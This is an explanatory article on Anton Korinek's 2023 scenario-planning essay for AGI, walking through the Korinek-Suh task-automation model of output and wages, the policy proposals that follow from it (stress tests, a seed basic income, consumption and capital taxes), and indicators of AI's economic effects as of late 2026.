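# Anton Korinek's "Scenario Planning for an A(G)I Future" and its three AI scenarios

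## The 2023 essay: three scenarios, each given more than a 10 percent chance

*Scenario Planning for an A(G)I Future* is a four-page essay by the economist Anton Korinek about how governments should prepare for artificial intelligence (AI) when nobody knows how fast it will advance. It appeared in the December 2023 issue of *Finance & Development*, the magazine of the International Monetary Fund (IMF), and online as *Scenario Planning for an AGI Future*, dated 2 December. Korinek described three scenarios for economic policymakers: AI changes work much as earlier technologies did, AI becomes able to do all human work after 20 years, or AI reaches that point within five years. He estimated that each had a greater than 10 percent chance of happening, said he was highly uncertain, and gave no other odds.

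Korinek, a professor at the University of Virginia, studied financial crises, the subject of his doctorate, before turning to AI. He had taken a course on neural networks as a student, and he told the Complexity Science Hub, a research institute in Austria, that the birth of his first child in 2015 led him to commit to AI research. *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Income Distribution and Unemployment* (Korinek and Stiglitz, 2017) examined how AI could widen inequality and how taxes could compensate the losers, even if machines came to dominate human labor. According to the post *One Economist's Case for Taking AI Seriously* (Cole, 2026), he now also heads research on transformative AI at the AI company Anthropic.

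Korinek defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that can understand, learn and perform any intellectual task a human can. Scenario planning means preparing for several distinct futures instead of only the most likely one. Millett (2009), in *Should Probabilities Be Used with Scenarios?*, traces the method to Herman Kahn, who wrote out hypothetical paths to nuclear war at the RAND Corporation in the 1950s to persuade the US Air Force that events could go many ways. Pierre Wack made it famous in business at Royal Dutch Shell in 1972. Korinek takes his reason for using it from economics. Investors who cannot tell which asset will do well hold several, and Korinek thinks a government that cannot tell how far AI will go should likewise not base its plans on one prediction.

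### Compute, and Hinton's 5 to 20 years

Korinek starts from compute, the computational resources used to train or run an AI system. The compute behind the most advanced training runs had doubled every six months for a decade, which amounts to about a millionfold increase. Moore's Law, under which computer chips double in performance every two years, gives a factor of 32 over the same period. In *Preparing the Workforce for an Uncertain AI Future*, a written statement to a US Senate forum a month before the essay, Korinek (2023) wrote that algorithms had improved as well, so effective computing power was growing about tenfold a year. The growth in compute has continued. *Trends in AI*, a dashboard that the research group Epoch AI updated in November 2026, puts it at fivefold a year for frontier language models since 2020, or a doubling every 5.2 months.

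Compute is an input, however, and Korinek told the Senate that nobody knew how its growth would affect the abilities of the leading systems. He cited Geoffrey Hinton, a computer scientist who laid the theoretical foundations of deep learning, the technique behind today's AI, for a timeline. In May 2023, having just left Google, Hinton said he had "suddenly switched" his views on whether machines would become more intelligent than people. Fortune (2023) reported that he thought they were "very close to it now". He estimated that it would happen in 5 to 20 years, but said he wasn't very confident in that estimate.

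In *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, a later version of the working paper behind the essay's charts, Korinek and Suh (2024) say explicitly that their two AGI scenarios span Hinton's range. The five and 20 years are therefore the ends of one scientist's guess, and no forecasting model produced them. In the Senate statement, Korinek reported that Hinton expected AI to become smarter than humans, but in the essay he presented this as a conjecture about AGI.

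Korinek's guess was fairly close to the field's forecasts. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), which came out a month after the essay, reports a 2023 survey that asked when machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Individual answers varied widely, but the combined forecast gave a 10 percent chance by 2027 and a 50 percent chance by 2047. This implies at least a 10 percent chance by the end of 2028, about the same as Korinek's minimum for AGI within five years, and somewhat less than a 50 percent chance by 2043. A year earlier, the same question had yielded 2029 and 2060. Because the median moved 13 years in one year, the survey is weak support for any particular date, but it does support Korinek's claim that the uncertainty was large.

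### Does human work run out?

People disagree over dates partly because they disagree about the human brain. Korinek orders work tasks by their complexity, which he and Suh prefer to measure by the compute a machine needs to perform them. Adding up numbers in a spreadsheet takes almost no compute, while walking on two legs over uneven ground takes a great deal, even though people do it without thinking. At any time, machines can do every task below a certain level of complexity, called the frontier of automation. The frontier rises as computing improves, and workers' prospects depend on whether there will always be human tasks above it.

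If task complexity is unbounded, there will always be work left for people. Machines take over the simpler tasks and people move on to harder ones, as they have done since the Industrial Revolution. People who expect AI to follow this pattern can cite that history as evidence.

If task complexity is bounded, an automation frontier that keeps rising will eventually pass the limit, leaving displaced workers no harder work to move into. On this view, the brain is a computing device that turns sights and sounds into actions, thoughts and emotions, and even creativity and intuition are outputs of its circuits. The complexity of what it can do is therefore limited. Korinek adds that on many measures the leading models were already close to the brain in computational complexity in 2023, and that machines exchange information much faster than people can through speech and the senses.

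In the essay, Korinek does not choose between the two views. In his Senate statement, he argued against the sceptics, including economists who had studied earlier waves of innovation and pointed out that the economy had always created new jobs when machines took the old ones. He replied that new jobs recombine abilities people already have, so a machine that acquired all those abilities would be as good as a person at the new jobs. Korinek and Suh give the example of prompt engineering, the job of writing instructions for AI systems. It consists of deciding what one wants, writing a request, reading the result and judging whether to try again, all of which people could do long before the job existed.

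This is a good answer to an argument from history alone, because machines have never had the full set of human abilities, but it does not show that they will have them soon. A machine with as much computing power as a brain need not have the brain's skills, and even if the complexity of human tasks has a limit, automation could take another 60 years to reach it. A person could therefore accept the bounded view and still expect the economy of 2043 to look much like business as usual.

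### The scenarios and their dates

Korinek linked one scenario to the unbounded view and the other two to the bounded view. The dates in the table are counted from the essay's publication.

| Scenario | Label in the essay | When AGI arrives | What happens to work |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | Traditional, business as usual | Not in this scenario | AI automates a range of cognitive tasks, and the affected workers move into jobs that are on average more productive |
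| II | Baseline | After 20 years, about the end of 2043 | AI advances gradually until it can perform all human work tasks, which devalues labor |
| III | Aggressive | Within five years, by about the end of 2028 | The same as in the baseline scenario, on a shorter timeline |

Korinek uses "baseline" only as a name, though economists often use the word for the case they think most likely. He gave the baseline AGI scenario, like the other two, more than a 10 percent chance.

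Korinek had already presented the three scenarios a few months before the essay. His September 2023 slides, *Transformative Advances in AI and Implications for Economic Policy*, listed growth as usual, AGI within 20 years and AGI within five, without probabilities. He assigned probabilities to them in his Senate statement of 1 November, where he called business as usual the "historical" scenario and compared it to the effects of the steam engine and electricity.

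He also described the aggressive scenario differently before the Senate. There he spoke of machines performing all *cognitive* work within five years, with robots still catching up, so office workers would lose their jobs well before manual workers did. In the essay, the aggressive scenario is the baseline scenario on a faster timeline, and AI can perform all human work tasks in both. If at the end of 2028 AI can do everything an accountant does and nothing a plumber does, the Senate version will have come true. It would be harder to say whether the essay's version had, because such a system fits Korinek's definition of AGI, which covers intellectual tasks, but not his description of what AGI does to work.

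Korinek told the Senate that he assigned "at least 10 percent" to each scenario, and a month later he wrote "greater than 10 percent", which excludes a probability of exactly 10 percent. He called himself highly uncertain both times and did not explain the change, so the new wording is not evidence that he had grown more confident.

### What the floors commit him to

A claim that a probability is greater than 10 percent sets a floor and leaves the actual figure open. Several floors together say more than each does alone, provided that the scenarios exclude one another. Write $p_1$, $p_2$ and $p_3$ for the probabilities of business as usual, AGI in 20 years and AGI within five, and $r$ for everything else that could happen. The four add up to 1, and each of the first three is above 0.1. Then:

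- $p_2 + p_3 > 0.2$, so the two AGI scenarios together get more than 20 percent.
- Each scenario stays below 80 percent, because the other two take up more than 20. This is an instance of a general rule in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014): the ceiling on a proposition is 1 minus the floor on its negation.
- $r < 0.7$, so Korinek leaves as much as almost 70 percent unassigned.

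The three scenarios are mutually exclusive in Korinek and Suh's model, because the business-as-usual economy does not reach AGI in finite time and AGI can arrive for the first time only once. The slides are less clear. "AGI within 20 years" would include AGI within five, and on that reading we could conclude only that the two AGI scenarios have a combined probability of more than 10 percent. The essay's wording suggests that they are separate, because in its 20-year scenario AI advances gradually and needs the full 20 years to reach the most complex cognitive tasks.

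The three scenarios leave at most 70 percent of the probability for other outcomes, such as AGI in ten years, which falls between the aggressive and baseline scenarios, or AGI in 40 years, which falls after both. How much remains for them depends on how literally one takes the baseline date. Hardly anyone would put 10 percent on AGI arriving in exactly 2043, so Korinek's number has to cover a range of years around it, but he did not say how wide. If the range includes AGI after 15 years, less probability remains for other outcomes. He may well have thought that his three scenarios covered most of what could happen.

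People with very different forecasts could accept these lower bounds. One person might give 78 percent to business as usual and 11 percent to each AGI scenario, while another might give 78 percent to AGI within five years and 11 percent to each of the other scenarios. Under these bounds, the probability of AGI by the end of 2043 could be anywhere from just over 20 percent to just under 90 percent.

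Scenario planners have long argued over whether to use probabilities. Kahn saw no value in them and Wack opposed them. Millett reports that their followers worry that probabilities suggest a precision nobody has, and that managers will plan only for the most probable scenario. Derbyshire, Feduzi and Runde report in *Borrowing from Keynes' A Treatise on Probability* that Shell also objected because probabilities assume a complete list of mutually exclusive outcomes, and the distant future holds possibilities that nobody has thought to list. After more than 100 scenario projects, Millett favored using probabilities where an organization is comfortable with them. He found that teams and executives otherwise drift toward the scenarios they like, and that probabilities force them to look at likely ones they would rather dismiss.

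Korinek's minimum probabilities fall between these positions. They don't require a complete list of scenarios, so Shell's objection does not apply to them, but they still make it hard for a finance ministry to dismiss AGI as too remote to plan for, which was roughly their purpose. Korinek later told Sablik (2025), in the interview *Anton Korinek*, that he wanted a plan ready in case the more radical scenarios came about, so that governments could activate it once they saw how AI had developed.

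A calculation that Korinek does not make shows when a floor is enough for that. Suppose a precaution costs $C$, averts a loss $L$ if a certain scenario comes about, and does nothing otherwise. It is worth its cost when $pL > C$, where $p$ is the scenario's probability. If $p$ is above 0.1, every precaution that averts a loss of at least ten times its cost is worth taking, and no more precise estimate of $p$ is needed. A precaution that works equally well in both AGI scenarios has to avert only five times its cost, since their joint probability is above 0.2. Studying the scenarios and drawing up contingency plans cost very little compared with the collapse in wages that follows AGI in Korinek and Suh's model, so the floors are enough to justify such work.

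The 10 percent floors don't settle whether more expensive measures are worthwhile. A measure that prevents losses worth three times its cost in either AGI scenario pays off on average only if the combined probability of the two scenarios is above one third, and the floors allow it to be higher or lower. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a general problem for decisions with imprecise probabilities, in which different actions can be best under the different probabilities that a person's beliefs permit, and the options are then incomparable. The floors also don't show which scenario is more likely. A government with money for either a large retraining program, which pays off if displaced workers find better jobs, or a new system of income support, which pays off if they do not, would need to know which outcome is more likely, and by how much.

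## The economic model behind the charts: why wages rise and then collapse

The essay's charts of output and wages come from Korinek and Suh's model of automation. Output grows much faster in the two AGI scenarios than under business as usual. Wages rise at first in all three scenarios, but in the AGI scenarios they collapse shortly before machines can do everything. The faster growth and the wage collapse both happen because machines, which an economy can keep building, replace scarce workers.

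### Tasks, machines and output

Korinek and Suh divide work into "atomistic" tasks, which are much smaller than the duties in a job description. Teaching economics, for example, involves recalling theories, preparing slides, answering questions and reading students' faces. Each task has a fixed complexity. The automation index, $I$, is the highest complexity that can be automated, and it grows exponentially. One unit of capital does as much as one unit of labor on tasks below $I$, but only labor can do the tasks above it.

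Producing anything requires a combination of tasks. Economists use the elasticity of substitution, $\sigma$, to measure how easily more of one input makes up for less of another. Korinek and Suh set it below one, which makes tasks complements. In teaching, for example, better slides are of little use if nobody can answer the students' questions. When machines do some tasks cheaply, the tasks that only people can do limit output, and people earn high wages for doing them.

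As long as labor is scarce in this sense, output is

$$Y = A\left[K^{\frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}}F^{\frac{1}{\sigma}} + L^{\frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}}(1-F)^{\frac{1}{\sigma}}\right]^{\frac{\sigma}{\sigma-1}}$$

$Y$ is output, $K$ is capital (including computers and robots), $L$ is labor, and $A$ is the general level of productivity. $F$ is the share of tasks that machines can do, which the paper writes as $\Phi(I)$. The first term in the brackets is the contribution of capital, spread over the automated tasks, and the second is that of labor, spread over the rest. In a competitive market, workers earn what one more unit of labor would add to output:

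$$w = A^{\frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}}\left(\frac{Y}{L}\right)^{\frac{1}{\sigma}}(1-F)^{\frac{1}{\sigma}}$$

These formulas hold until $F$ reaches $K/(K+L)$. Past that threshold, there are too few human-only tasks to employ everyone productively, so some people work on tasks that machines also do. An extra worker then adds as much output as an extra machine. Output becomes $A(K+L)$, and a unit of labor and a unit of capital both earn $A$.

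### A worked example

To illustrate with made-up numbers, let $\sigma = 0.5$, $A = 1$, $K = 3$ and $L = 1$. Output is then $1/(F^2/3 + (1-F)^2)$, the wage is output squared times $(1-F)^2$, and the threshold is $F = 0.75$.

| Share of tasks automated ($F$) | Output | Wage | Return on a unit of capital | Labor share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 100% |
| 0.25 | 1.71 | 1.65 | 0.02 | 96% |
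| 0.5 | 3 | 2.25 | 0.25 | 75% |
| 0.75 or more | 4 | 1 | 1 | 25% |

Automation affects the wage in two ways. It puts plentiful capital to work on more tasks, which raises output and makes the remaining human work more valuable. It also crowds workers into fewer tasks, so each additional worker adds less to output. In this example the first effect is stronger until machines can do half of all tasks, and the second is stronger after that. Between $F = 0.5$ and $F = 0.75$, output rises by a third while the wage falls by more than half.

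Wages fall later and more steeply when capital is more plentiful and tasks are harder to substitute for one another. In Korinek and Suh's example with ten units of capital per unit of labor and an elasticity of substitution of 0.2, total wages rise until machines can do about 83 percent of tasks, then drop by about 85 percent before that share reaches 91 percent. Workers in such an economy could learn very little from a long record of rising wages about how further automation would affect them.

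### The race between automation and capital

The example holds capital fixed, but automation makes capital more profitable, so people invest more. The additional capital raises wages because the tasks only humans can do become scarcer relative to what machines produce. Wages therefore depend on whether investment keeps pace with automation. If capital in the example had grown from 3 to 9 by the time machines could do 75 percent of tasks, the wage would be 4 instead of 1, and the threshold would have moved up to 90 percent.

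If the complexity of human tasks has no limit, investment can keep pace with automation indefinitely, but only if automation is slow enough. Korinek and Suh measure the speed of automation by how fast the share of tasks left to people shrinks. With the parameters of their simulations, wages grow forever if that share shrinks by less than 18 percent a year, and they grow fastest when it shrinks by 9 percent. If it shrinks by more than 18 percent a year, wages fall to $A$ and stay there, even though there are always some tasks that only people can do.

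If complexity is bounded, no amount of saving prevents the collapse. Once machines can do every task, an extra worker adds as much output as an extra machine, $A$, however many machines there are. With enough capital, the wage in the example could in principle approach 100 when machines can do 90 percent of tasks and 10,000 when they can do 99 percent, but it is 1 when they can do them all. The definition of AGI therefore matters a great deal. If machines can do 99 percent of tasks, workers are in a strong position when there are far more than 99 units of capital for each unit of labor, and in a weak one when there are fewer.

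### The simulated scenarios

All the simulations start from the same economy. Machines can already do 60.8 percent of tasks, there are 4.6 units of capital per unit of labor, productivity is 0.5 and the elasticity is 0.5. Korinek and Suh chose the first two numbers so that workers begin with 66 percent of income. The scenarios differ in how the complexity of tasks is distributed.

| Scenario | Distribution of task complexity | Results for output and wages |
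|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | Pareto, with an endless tail of harder tasks; the share left to people shrinks by 1 percent a year | Output grows about 2 percent a year, and wages rise roughly in step |
| Baseline AGI | Bounded; machines can do everything after 20 years | Wages grow slightly, then collapse before year 20; output growth settles at 18 percent a year |
| Aggressive AGI | Bounded; machines can do everything after five years | Wages collapse after about three years, and growth takes off earlier |
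| Bout of automation | A mixture of the two types | Wages collapse early, then recover from about year 9 |

The parameters imply a starting wage of about 1.40 and a wage of 0.5 after the collapse, which is 64 percent lower. The wage then stays at 0.5 while output doubles about every four years, so the labor share approaches zero.

Some of these results are close to assumptions. The timelines of 20 and five years are inputs, and the 18 percent growth rate follows from a few parameters. Once machines can do everything, a unit of capital produces 0.5 units of output a year. Subtracting 0.1 for depreciation and 0.04 for people's impatience, then dividing by a risk-aversion parameter of 2, gives 0.18. Nobody has observed a fully automated economy, so the 0.5 can't be checked against data. The collapse in wages at full automation is more robust because it doesn't depend on how much people save.

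If capital stayed at 4.6, the wage would peak when machines could do about 58 percent of tasks. The simulations begin just past that, at 60.8 percent, so wages can rise in them only because of investment. Autor and Kausik (2026), in *Resolving the automation paradox*, reach a more hopeful estimate for real economies. They also find that wages first rise and then fall as automation lowers the labor share, but they estimate that the United States and eleven other industrialized countries are still on the rising side. They attribute 16 percent of US real wage growth between 1954 and 2019 to the falling labor share. If they are right, automation has more room to raise wages than the simulations allow, though this would not change what happens when machines can do everything.

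The essay left out the fourth scenario, the bout of automation, in which AI quickly automates a large share of tasks, perhaps most office work, but an endless tail of harder or legally protected tasks remains. Wages fall to the return on capital because investment cannot keep up. Automation then slows, capital accumulates, and after about nine years labor is scarce again. This resembles the Senate version of the aggressive scenario, in which robots lag behind. The bout of automation also requires different policies, because workers who expect their wages to recover need temporary support.

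### Limits of the charts

Korinek calls the essay's chart an illustration of possibilities rather than a precise prediction. He cautions that the model describes an efficient economy with competitive wages. Where minimum wages or long contracts keep pay from falling, a drop in the demand for labor would cause unemployment instead. The single wage also hides differences between workers. In an extension where people differ in the hardest task they can do, Korinek and Suh find that a shrinking group at the top could earn ever more while everyone else's pay falls to the return on capital.

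AI may also spread more slowly than the technology allows, because of regulation, organizational friction or chip shortages. Korinek (2024), in *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI*, adds that machines will need practice to acquire knowledge that nobody has written down, and that clients may keep trusting human doctors and lawyers even when they only pass on an AI's advice. He expects most such obstacles to weaken with time. These obstacles are good reasons to doubt that wages would collapse in year three of the aggressive scenario, but weaker reasons to doubt that wages would eventually fall.

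The main simulations also hold productivity, $A$, constant, which is why wages never recover after AGI. If AI automates research as well, $A$ rises and wages rise with it. In Korinek and Suh's simulation of this case, growth keeps accelerating until output becomes infinite shortly after year ten, which could not happen in a real economy. Adding a resource in fixed supply, such as land or minerals, has the opposite effect. When such a resource receives 10 percent of income, wages peak after about ten years and labor stops being scarce after 25 years, even under business as usual. Korinek and Suh think both forces are likely to matter, but they do not combine them in one model. Their framework therefore leaves open how high wages would be long after AGI and whether they would rise steadily under business as usual.

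Society could also decide to keep some jobs for people. Korinek and Suh call these "nostalgic jobs" and give priests and judges as examples. They simulate a government that limits automation in the baseline AGI scenario to make wages grow as fast as possible. The government does nothing until year 14, then holds automation back, and wages grow exponentially instead of collapsing. The lost output is small at first but eventually reaches almost 100 percent of what the economy could have produced. Letting automation proceed and compensating workers would therefore be cheaper, provided the government could collect and distribute the money.

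### Do new tasks rescue wages?

Many economists would object that the list of tasks is not fixed. In *Automation and New Tasks*, Acemoglu and Restrepo (2019) argue that technology also creates tasks in which people have an advantage over machines, and that these new tasks always raise the demand for labor and its share of income. They call this the reinstatement effect. Their analysis of US industries shows that the effect isn't guaranteed. Over the three decades before they wrote, reinstatement had weakened and displacement had sped up, especially in manufacturing.

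Korinek and Suh reply that new jobs, such as prompt engineering, only recombine old atomistic tasks. This is convincing about the eventual outcome but much less so about the path to it. New jobs can change how much of each atomistic task the economy needs. If they rely heavily on abilities that machines lack, the automated share $F$ falls even though no ability is new. In the worked example, a fall in $F$ from 0.75 to 0.5 would raise the wage from 1 to 2.25. Korinek and Suh rule this out by keeping the distribution of tasks fixed, so their model may well put the collapse too early. Whether new jobs contain only old abilities is also hard to test, because no database records work in such fine detail. Korinek's later model, in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), includes a parameter for the number of new human tasks per automated one.

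A related objection is that people will always have something worth selling to machines because of comparative advantage, the principle that two parties can gain from trade even if one is better at everything. Korinek answers that the principle guarantees some gain from trade, but that the gain could be small and could shrink. Horses still have a comparative advantage over engines in some work, but the combustion engine greatly reduced their economic value.

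### Restrepo's more hopeful wage result

Pascual Restrepo, who co-wrote the work on new tasks, later modeled an economy with AGI in *We Won't be Missed* (2025). In his model, computers can do every kind of work with a finite amount of compute, and the supply of compute grows without limit. Wages end up tied to the value of the compute needed to replace a worker, and the labor share falls to zero. These results agree with Korinek and Suh, but Restrepo also proves that total wages never fall below their level before AGI.

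In his proof, Korinek imagines a small group of workers who move to a zone without AGI, where they would produce as they did before and earn the old wage. If wages outside were lower, moving them would raise total output. That is impossible in an efficient economy, which already produces as much as it can, so wages outside must be at least as high as the old wage.

The two results are compatible because they start from different points. Restrepo's economy before AGI has no compute and no automation. The equivalent in Korinek and Suh's model is $F = 0$, where the wage is $A$, the same as after full automation. In the worked example, both wages are 1. Korinek and Suh measure their 64 percent fall from an economy in which people already work with a lot of machinery, which better describes the present. A group that left for a zone without AGI today would want to take machines along, and it would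 have to pay what the AGI economy pays for them. In Korinek and Suh's simulations, the return on a unit of capital roughly triples, from about 0.16 to 0.5. Restrepo acknowledges that his argument fails when production needs other scarce resources, for which the zone would have to compete.

In these models, the path of wages on the way to AGI also depends on what limits automation. When compute is the constraint, Restrepo finds that total wages rise smoothly throughout, because firms automate a task only once they have enough compute to make it worthwhile. When algorithms are the constraint, firms already have the compute and automate a task as soon as they know how. Workers whose skills machines cannot yet copy earn a premium, but they lose it suddenly when the last of their tasks is automated. Korinek and Suh's economy resembles this second case until wages collapse, because it has plenty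 of capital and can automate more only as the automation index rises. Evidence that automation was limited by chips rather than know-how would therefore make a sudden collapse less likely.

Restrepo and Korinek and Suh disagree about whether jobs that stay human can keep wages growing. Restrepo calls work a bottleneck if the economy cannot keep growing without it, and supplementary otherwise. In his model, all bottleneck work is eventually automated. Some supplementary work may remain with people, but its pay cannot exceed the cost of automating it, so it offers stable jobs without rising wages. Korinek and Suh treat every task as a bottleneck, so reserving some for people can keep wages growing in their model. They include judges among their examples of jobs to reserve, while Restrepo lists judicial work as possibly supplementary. If the economy can grow without more judicial work, reserving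 that work for people will protect judges' jobs but do little to raise anyone's wages.

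## What policymakers were asked to do, and what the indicators show in 2026

Korinek's one hopeful conclusion from his model is that an AGI economy could afford to compensate workers if it had institutions for doing so, because the machines that push down wages also raise output. He advises governments to stress-test their economic and financial policies against each scenario, reform whatever fails, and have expert teams regularly revise the scenarios' probabilities. He also lists four kinds of indicators that could show which scenario is unfolding. By late 2026, AI's abilities, funding and use had all grown quickly, but its effects on productivity and employment were hard to find in national statistics.

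### Stress tests and two requests to the Senate

A stress test works out how an institution would perform in a scenario that may never happen. Two of the programs Korinek wanted examined show why this is useful. US unemployment insurance replaces part of a worker's lost wages for a limited number of weeks, and the Earned Income Tax Credit tops up the pay of low earners. Both suit the business-as-usual scenario, in which displaced workers find new jobs. After AGI, the insurance would run out while workers still had no prospect of a new job, and the tax credit would pay nothing to people without earnings.

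In his Senate statement, Korinek asked for a commission and a plan. On the commission, AI experts would lay out scenarios, including several with AGI, and economists would work out what each meant for jobs and incomes. The members would also examine how well the safety net protected people in each scenario, how to reform it, and how to raise revenue if labor's role declined. The Treasury and the Department of Health and Human Services would have 12 months to plan how to carry out the reforms that AGI might require. They would define eligibility, identify funding, find ways to deliver the money through existing systems such as Social Security, and write rules for adjusting benefits as automation progressed. The requests were meant to shorten the delay between a decision by Congress and the first payment, and neither would itself have changed taxes or benefits.

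Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner (2026) have since run a test of this kind on the US budget. *How Might Fiscal Policy Respond to the Rise of Artificial Intelligence?* examines four scenarios and declines to give them probabilities. In the mildest, AI raises annual productivity growth by half a percentage point and lifts all incomes in proportion. Federal debt in 30 years would be 39 percentage points of GDP lower than the 175 percent in official projections. About three quarters of the improvement comes from government spending growing more slowly than the economy, so much of it could vanish if Congress let spending grow with incomes, as it usually has.

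In their harshest scenario, the economy has 6 percent fewer workers, and all the extra income goes to capital owners in the top fifth of the distribution. That shock is severe by historical standards but far short of AGI, so a budget that could withstand it might still fail in either of Korinek's AGI scenarios. *Infinite Potential* (Sytsma, 2026) describes a more radical series of 26 RAND games, in which participants faced profound economic disruption from advanced AI and recommended ways to prepare for it.

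### A basic income that starts small

A universal basic income (UBI) is a regular, unconditional payment to everyone. Korinek told the Senate that a large UBI would be a mistake under business as usual because the existing safety net is better targeted and costs less. If one person in ten needs support, paying everyone costs ten times as much as paying only those in need, before taxes recover any of it. In *The Economics of Transformative AI*, a talk at the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco, Korinek (2025) added that the economy still needs people for many tasks, and a UBI could lead some of them to work less. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) raises the same concern but accepts that some form of UBI may become necessary if machines do nearly all work. Nearly everyone who lives on wages would then need help, and little output would be lost if people stopped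 working.

Korinek therefore proposed a "seed UBI", which would pay a nominal amount at first and grow automatically if a transformative scenario came about. The early payments are meant to get a universal payment system running, which takes a long time. Governments could also use the system in a recession, a natural disaster or a national security emergency.

The hard part is deciding when to raise the payments. Korinek suggested productivity growth and the pace of automation as guides but set no thresholds. Productivity growth alone would be a poor trigger because it can also rise when AI is making workers better off. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* discusses tying a UBI to total output or capital so that it stays relevant as the economy grows, but a seed UBI tied to output would grow much too slowly. In Korinek and Suh's simulations, output after AGI doubles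 about every four years. A payment of $10 a month that grew at the same rate would take about 27 years to reach $1,000. A seed UBI that replaced lost wages would have to claim a rapidly growing share of output, funded by taxes.

Governments would also have to decide whether to require recipients to work. Korinek and Megan Juelfs addressed this in *Preparing for the (Non-existent?) Future of Work* (2022). As Korinek and Lockwood summarize the result in *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, a work requirement is desirable only if work has benefits that people do not take into account when deciding whether to work. One person's job might strengthen social ties or political stability for others, or people might underestimate how much they value the structure of a working day. Without such benefits, people are best off receiving the money whether or not they work. Nobody knows how large these benefits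 would be in a society where few people had to work. Korinek still lists compulsory work as an open question in *Transformative AI* (2026), the slides for a Bank of England keynote.

### What to tax when labor earns less

Labor provides about three quarters of US federal tax revenue, according to *The future of tax policy* (Korinek and Lockwood, 2026). If labor's share of national income fell by a quarter and the tax system stayed the same, revenue would fall by about 19 percent relative to national income, before counting taxes on the additional capital income. More people would need support at the same time.

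Korinek and Lockwood consider two stages of AI development. For the first, in which AI displaces workers but people still consume most of what the economy produces, they recommend shifting taxes from labor to consumption. In their model, a constant consumption tax is equivalent to a tax on wages plus a one-time tax on existing wealth. A 25 percent tax on purchases, for example, is equivalent to a 20 percent tax on each. The wage part raises less as labor's share of income falls, but the tax still reaches the owners of capital when they spend. Unlike a consumption tax, taxes on robots or computing power would discourage the investment that makes the economy richer.

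Later, AGI systems might run companies by themselves and reinvest most of their earnings. Little of that output would reach human consumers, so even a consumption tax would miss most of it, and governments would need to tax the AI systems' capital directly. A higher rate gives people more today but leaves less capital to grow. In Korinek and Lockwood's simplest version of this problem, the best rate equals the rate at which people discount the future, often estimated at around 4 percent a year.

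Shifting to consumption taxes holds up well whether or not AGI arrives. Korinek and Lockwood say the mix of wage and consumption taxes is relatively unimportant in today's economy, so a country that shifted too early would lose little, while one that reached AGI would have a tax that still raised money. To address the common objection that consumption taxes fall hardest on the poor, governments can use transfers or tax spending at progressive rates. Korinek and Lockwood also favor public funds that invest in AI companies. Their returns would be large if AI transformed the economy. If AI stalled, returns might be modest, but a fund that bought its shares during a boom could lose a lot of money.

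### What preparation costs

Preparing for a future that never arrives takes money and officials' time, and politicians might expand a small universal payment because it is popular, even if it is not needed. *The Politics of Jobless Prosperity* objects on more basic grounds to the AI companies' plans for redistribution, arguing that nobody yet knows what an AGI economy will look like and that people usually win a new social contract by putting pressure on the powerful.

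Scalable measures address the objection about cost fairly well. Suppose a full UBI costs 100 units a year and the payment system costs 1. If the chance of AGI is 20 percent, roughly the minimum that Korinek's floors imply, the scalable version has an expected yearly cost of 21, compared with 100 for a full UBI introduced now and kept in every scenario. Scalable measures also partly address the objection about ignorance, since a government can build a payment system before it knows how much to pay. They do much less to address the political objection. A law that raises payments automatically depends on voters to defend it, and workers may have less influence once the economy no longer needs them.

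Google DeepMind researchers have compared a wider range of measures. Jacobs and Imas (2026), in *Economic Policy for AGI*, evaluate eleven policies by durability across scenarios, welfare and resilience, agency and democratic empowerment, and feasibility. Durability is essentially Korinek's test, while the other criteria cover matters he left mostly to the political process. A DeepMind research paper with the same title, *Economic Policy for AGI*, assesses 24 measures under conditions ranging from mild disruption to an economy without human labor. It recommends a "least regret" strategy built around a negative income tax, which pays people with low incomes and reduces the payment as they earn more.

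Suppose such a tax guarantees $1,000 a month and withdraws 50 cents for each dollar earned. Someone who earns $1,000 a month gets $500, and anyone who earns $2,000 or more gets nothing. Few people would qualify while wages were high, and payments would rise automatically when wages fell. The scheme needs no separate trigger, which is an advantage over the seed UBI. But the government must offer the full guarantee from the start, track everyone's income and accept that the withdrawal rate gives people less reason to work. The paper's rankings come from an automated, multi-agent evaluation, which is weaker evidence than a trial with real recipients. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* commits $200 million to a fund for trials and evaluations of promising policies, so more trials may be coming.

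### The four indicators in late 2026

Korinek considers technological benchmarks the most direct measure of how well AI performs a wide range of work tasks. In April 2025, he reported that OpenAI's latest reasoning model solved 99.5 percent of problems on a leading US high-school mathematics exam. In late 2026, Imas, an economist at Google DeepMind, described exponential increases in the capabilities of AI agents, which carry out tasks on their own. But high scores are an imperfect guide to performance at work. Korinek noted in 2025 that people had sometimes gamed one popular chatbot ranking, and that he was still better than the systems at making connections beyond the limited amount of information they process at once.

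Korinek told Cole that investment in AI had grown by a factor of 2.5 in each of the past two years. Investment shows what companies expect AI to do, but they could be wrong. Korinek said the sums are hard to justify unless AI keeps improving.

In the essay, Korinek wanted adoption data to show whether companies throughout the economy were putting AI to good use, which is harder to measure than usage. Korinek and colleagues report that measured AI usage has grown rapidly, but in September 2026 he said companies were still working out how best to use it.

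Korinek told Cole that by some measures AI production is growing by more than 2,000 percent a year, but little of this growth has reached the wider economy, which Imas describes as almost unchanged. Dynan and colleagues report that official US budget projections assume AI will add only 0.1 percentage points a year to productivity growth in nonfarm businesses over the coming decade. Korinek and colleagues describe AI's effects on the labor market so far as relatively muted, with mixed evidence on starting wages in the most exposed occupations.

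### Korinek's twelve-month forecast

In his San Francisco talk on 22 April 2025, Korinek said his median expectation was that AI agents would noticeably affect productivity and the labor market within 12 months. He expected the productivity gain to appear in macroeconomic statistics, but stressed that he was not very confident in the forecast.

It did not come true. In an interview Cole published in September 2026, nearly five months after the deadline, Korinek said that "from big macro perspectives, you can't really see AI anywhere yet." In an accompanying video, he said AI had no visible effect on growth, productivity or unemployment statistics, which he called puzzling. In January 2026, he and Lockwood had written that evidence was emerging that disappointing job data might be related to AI, but that this was not yet clear.

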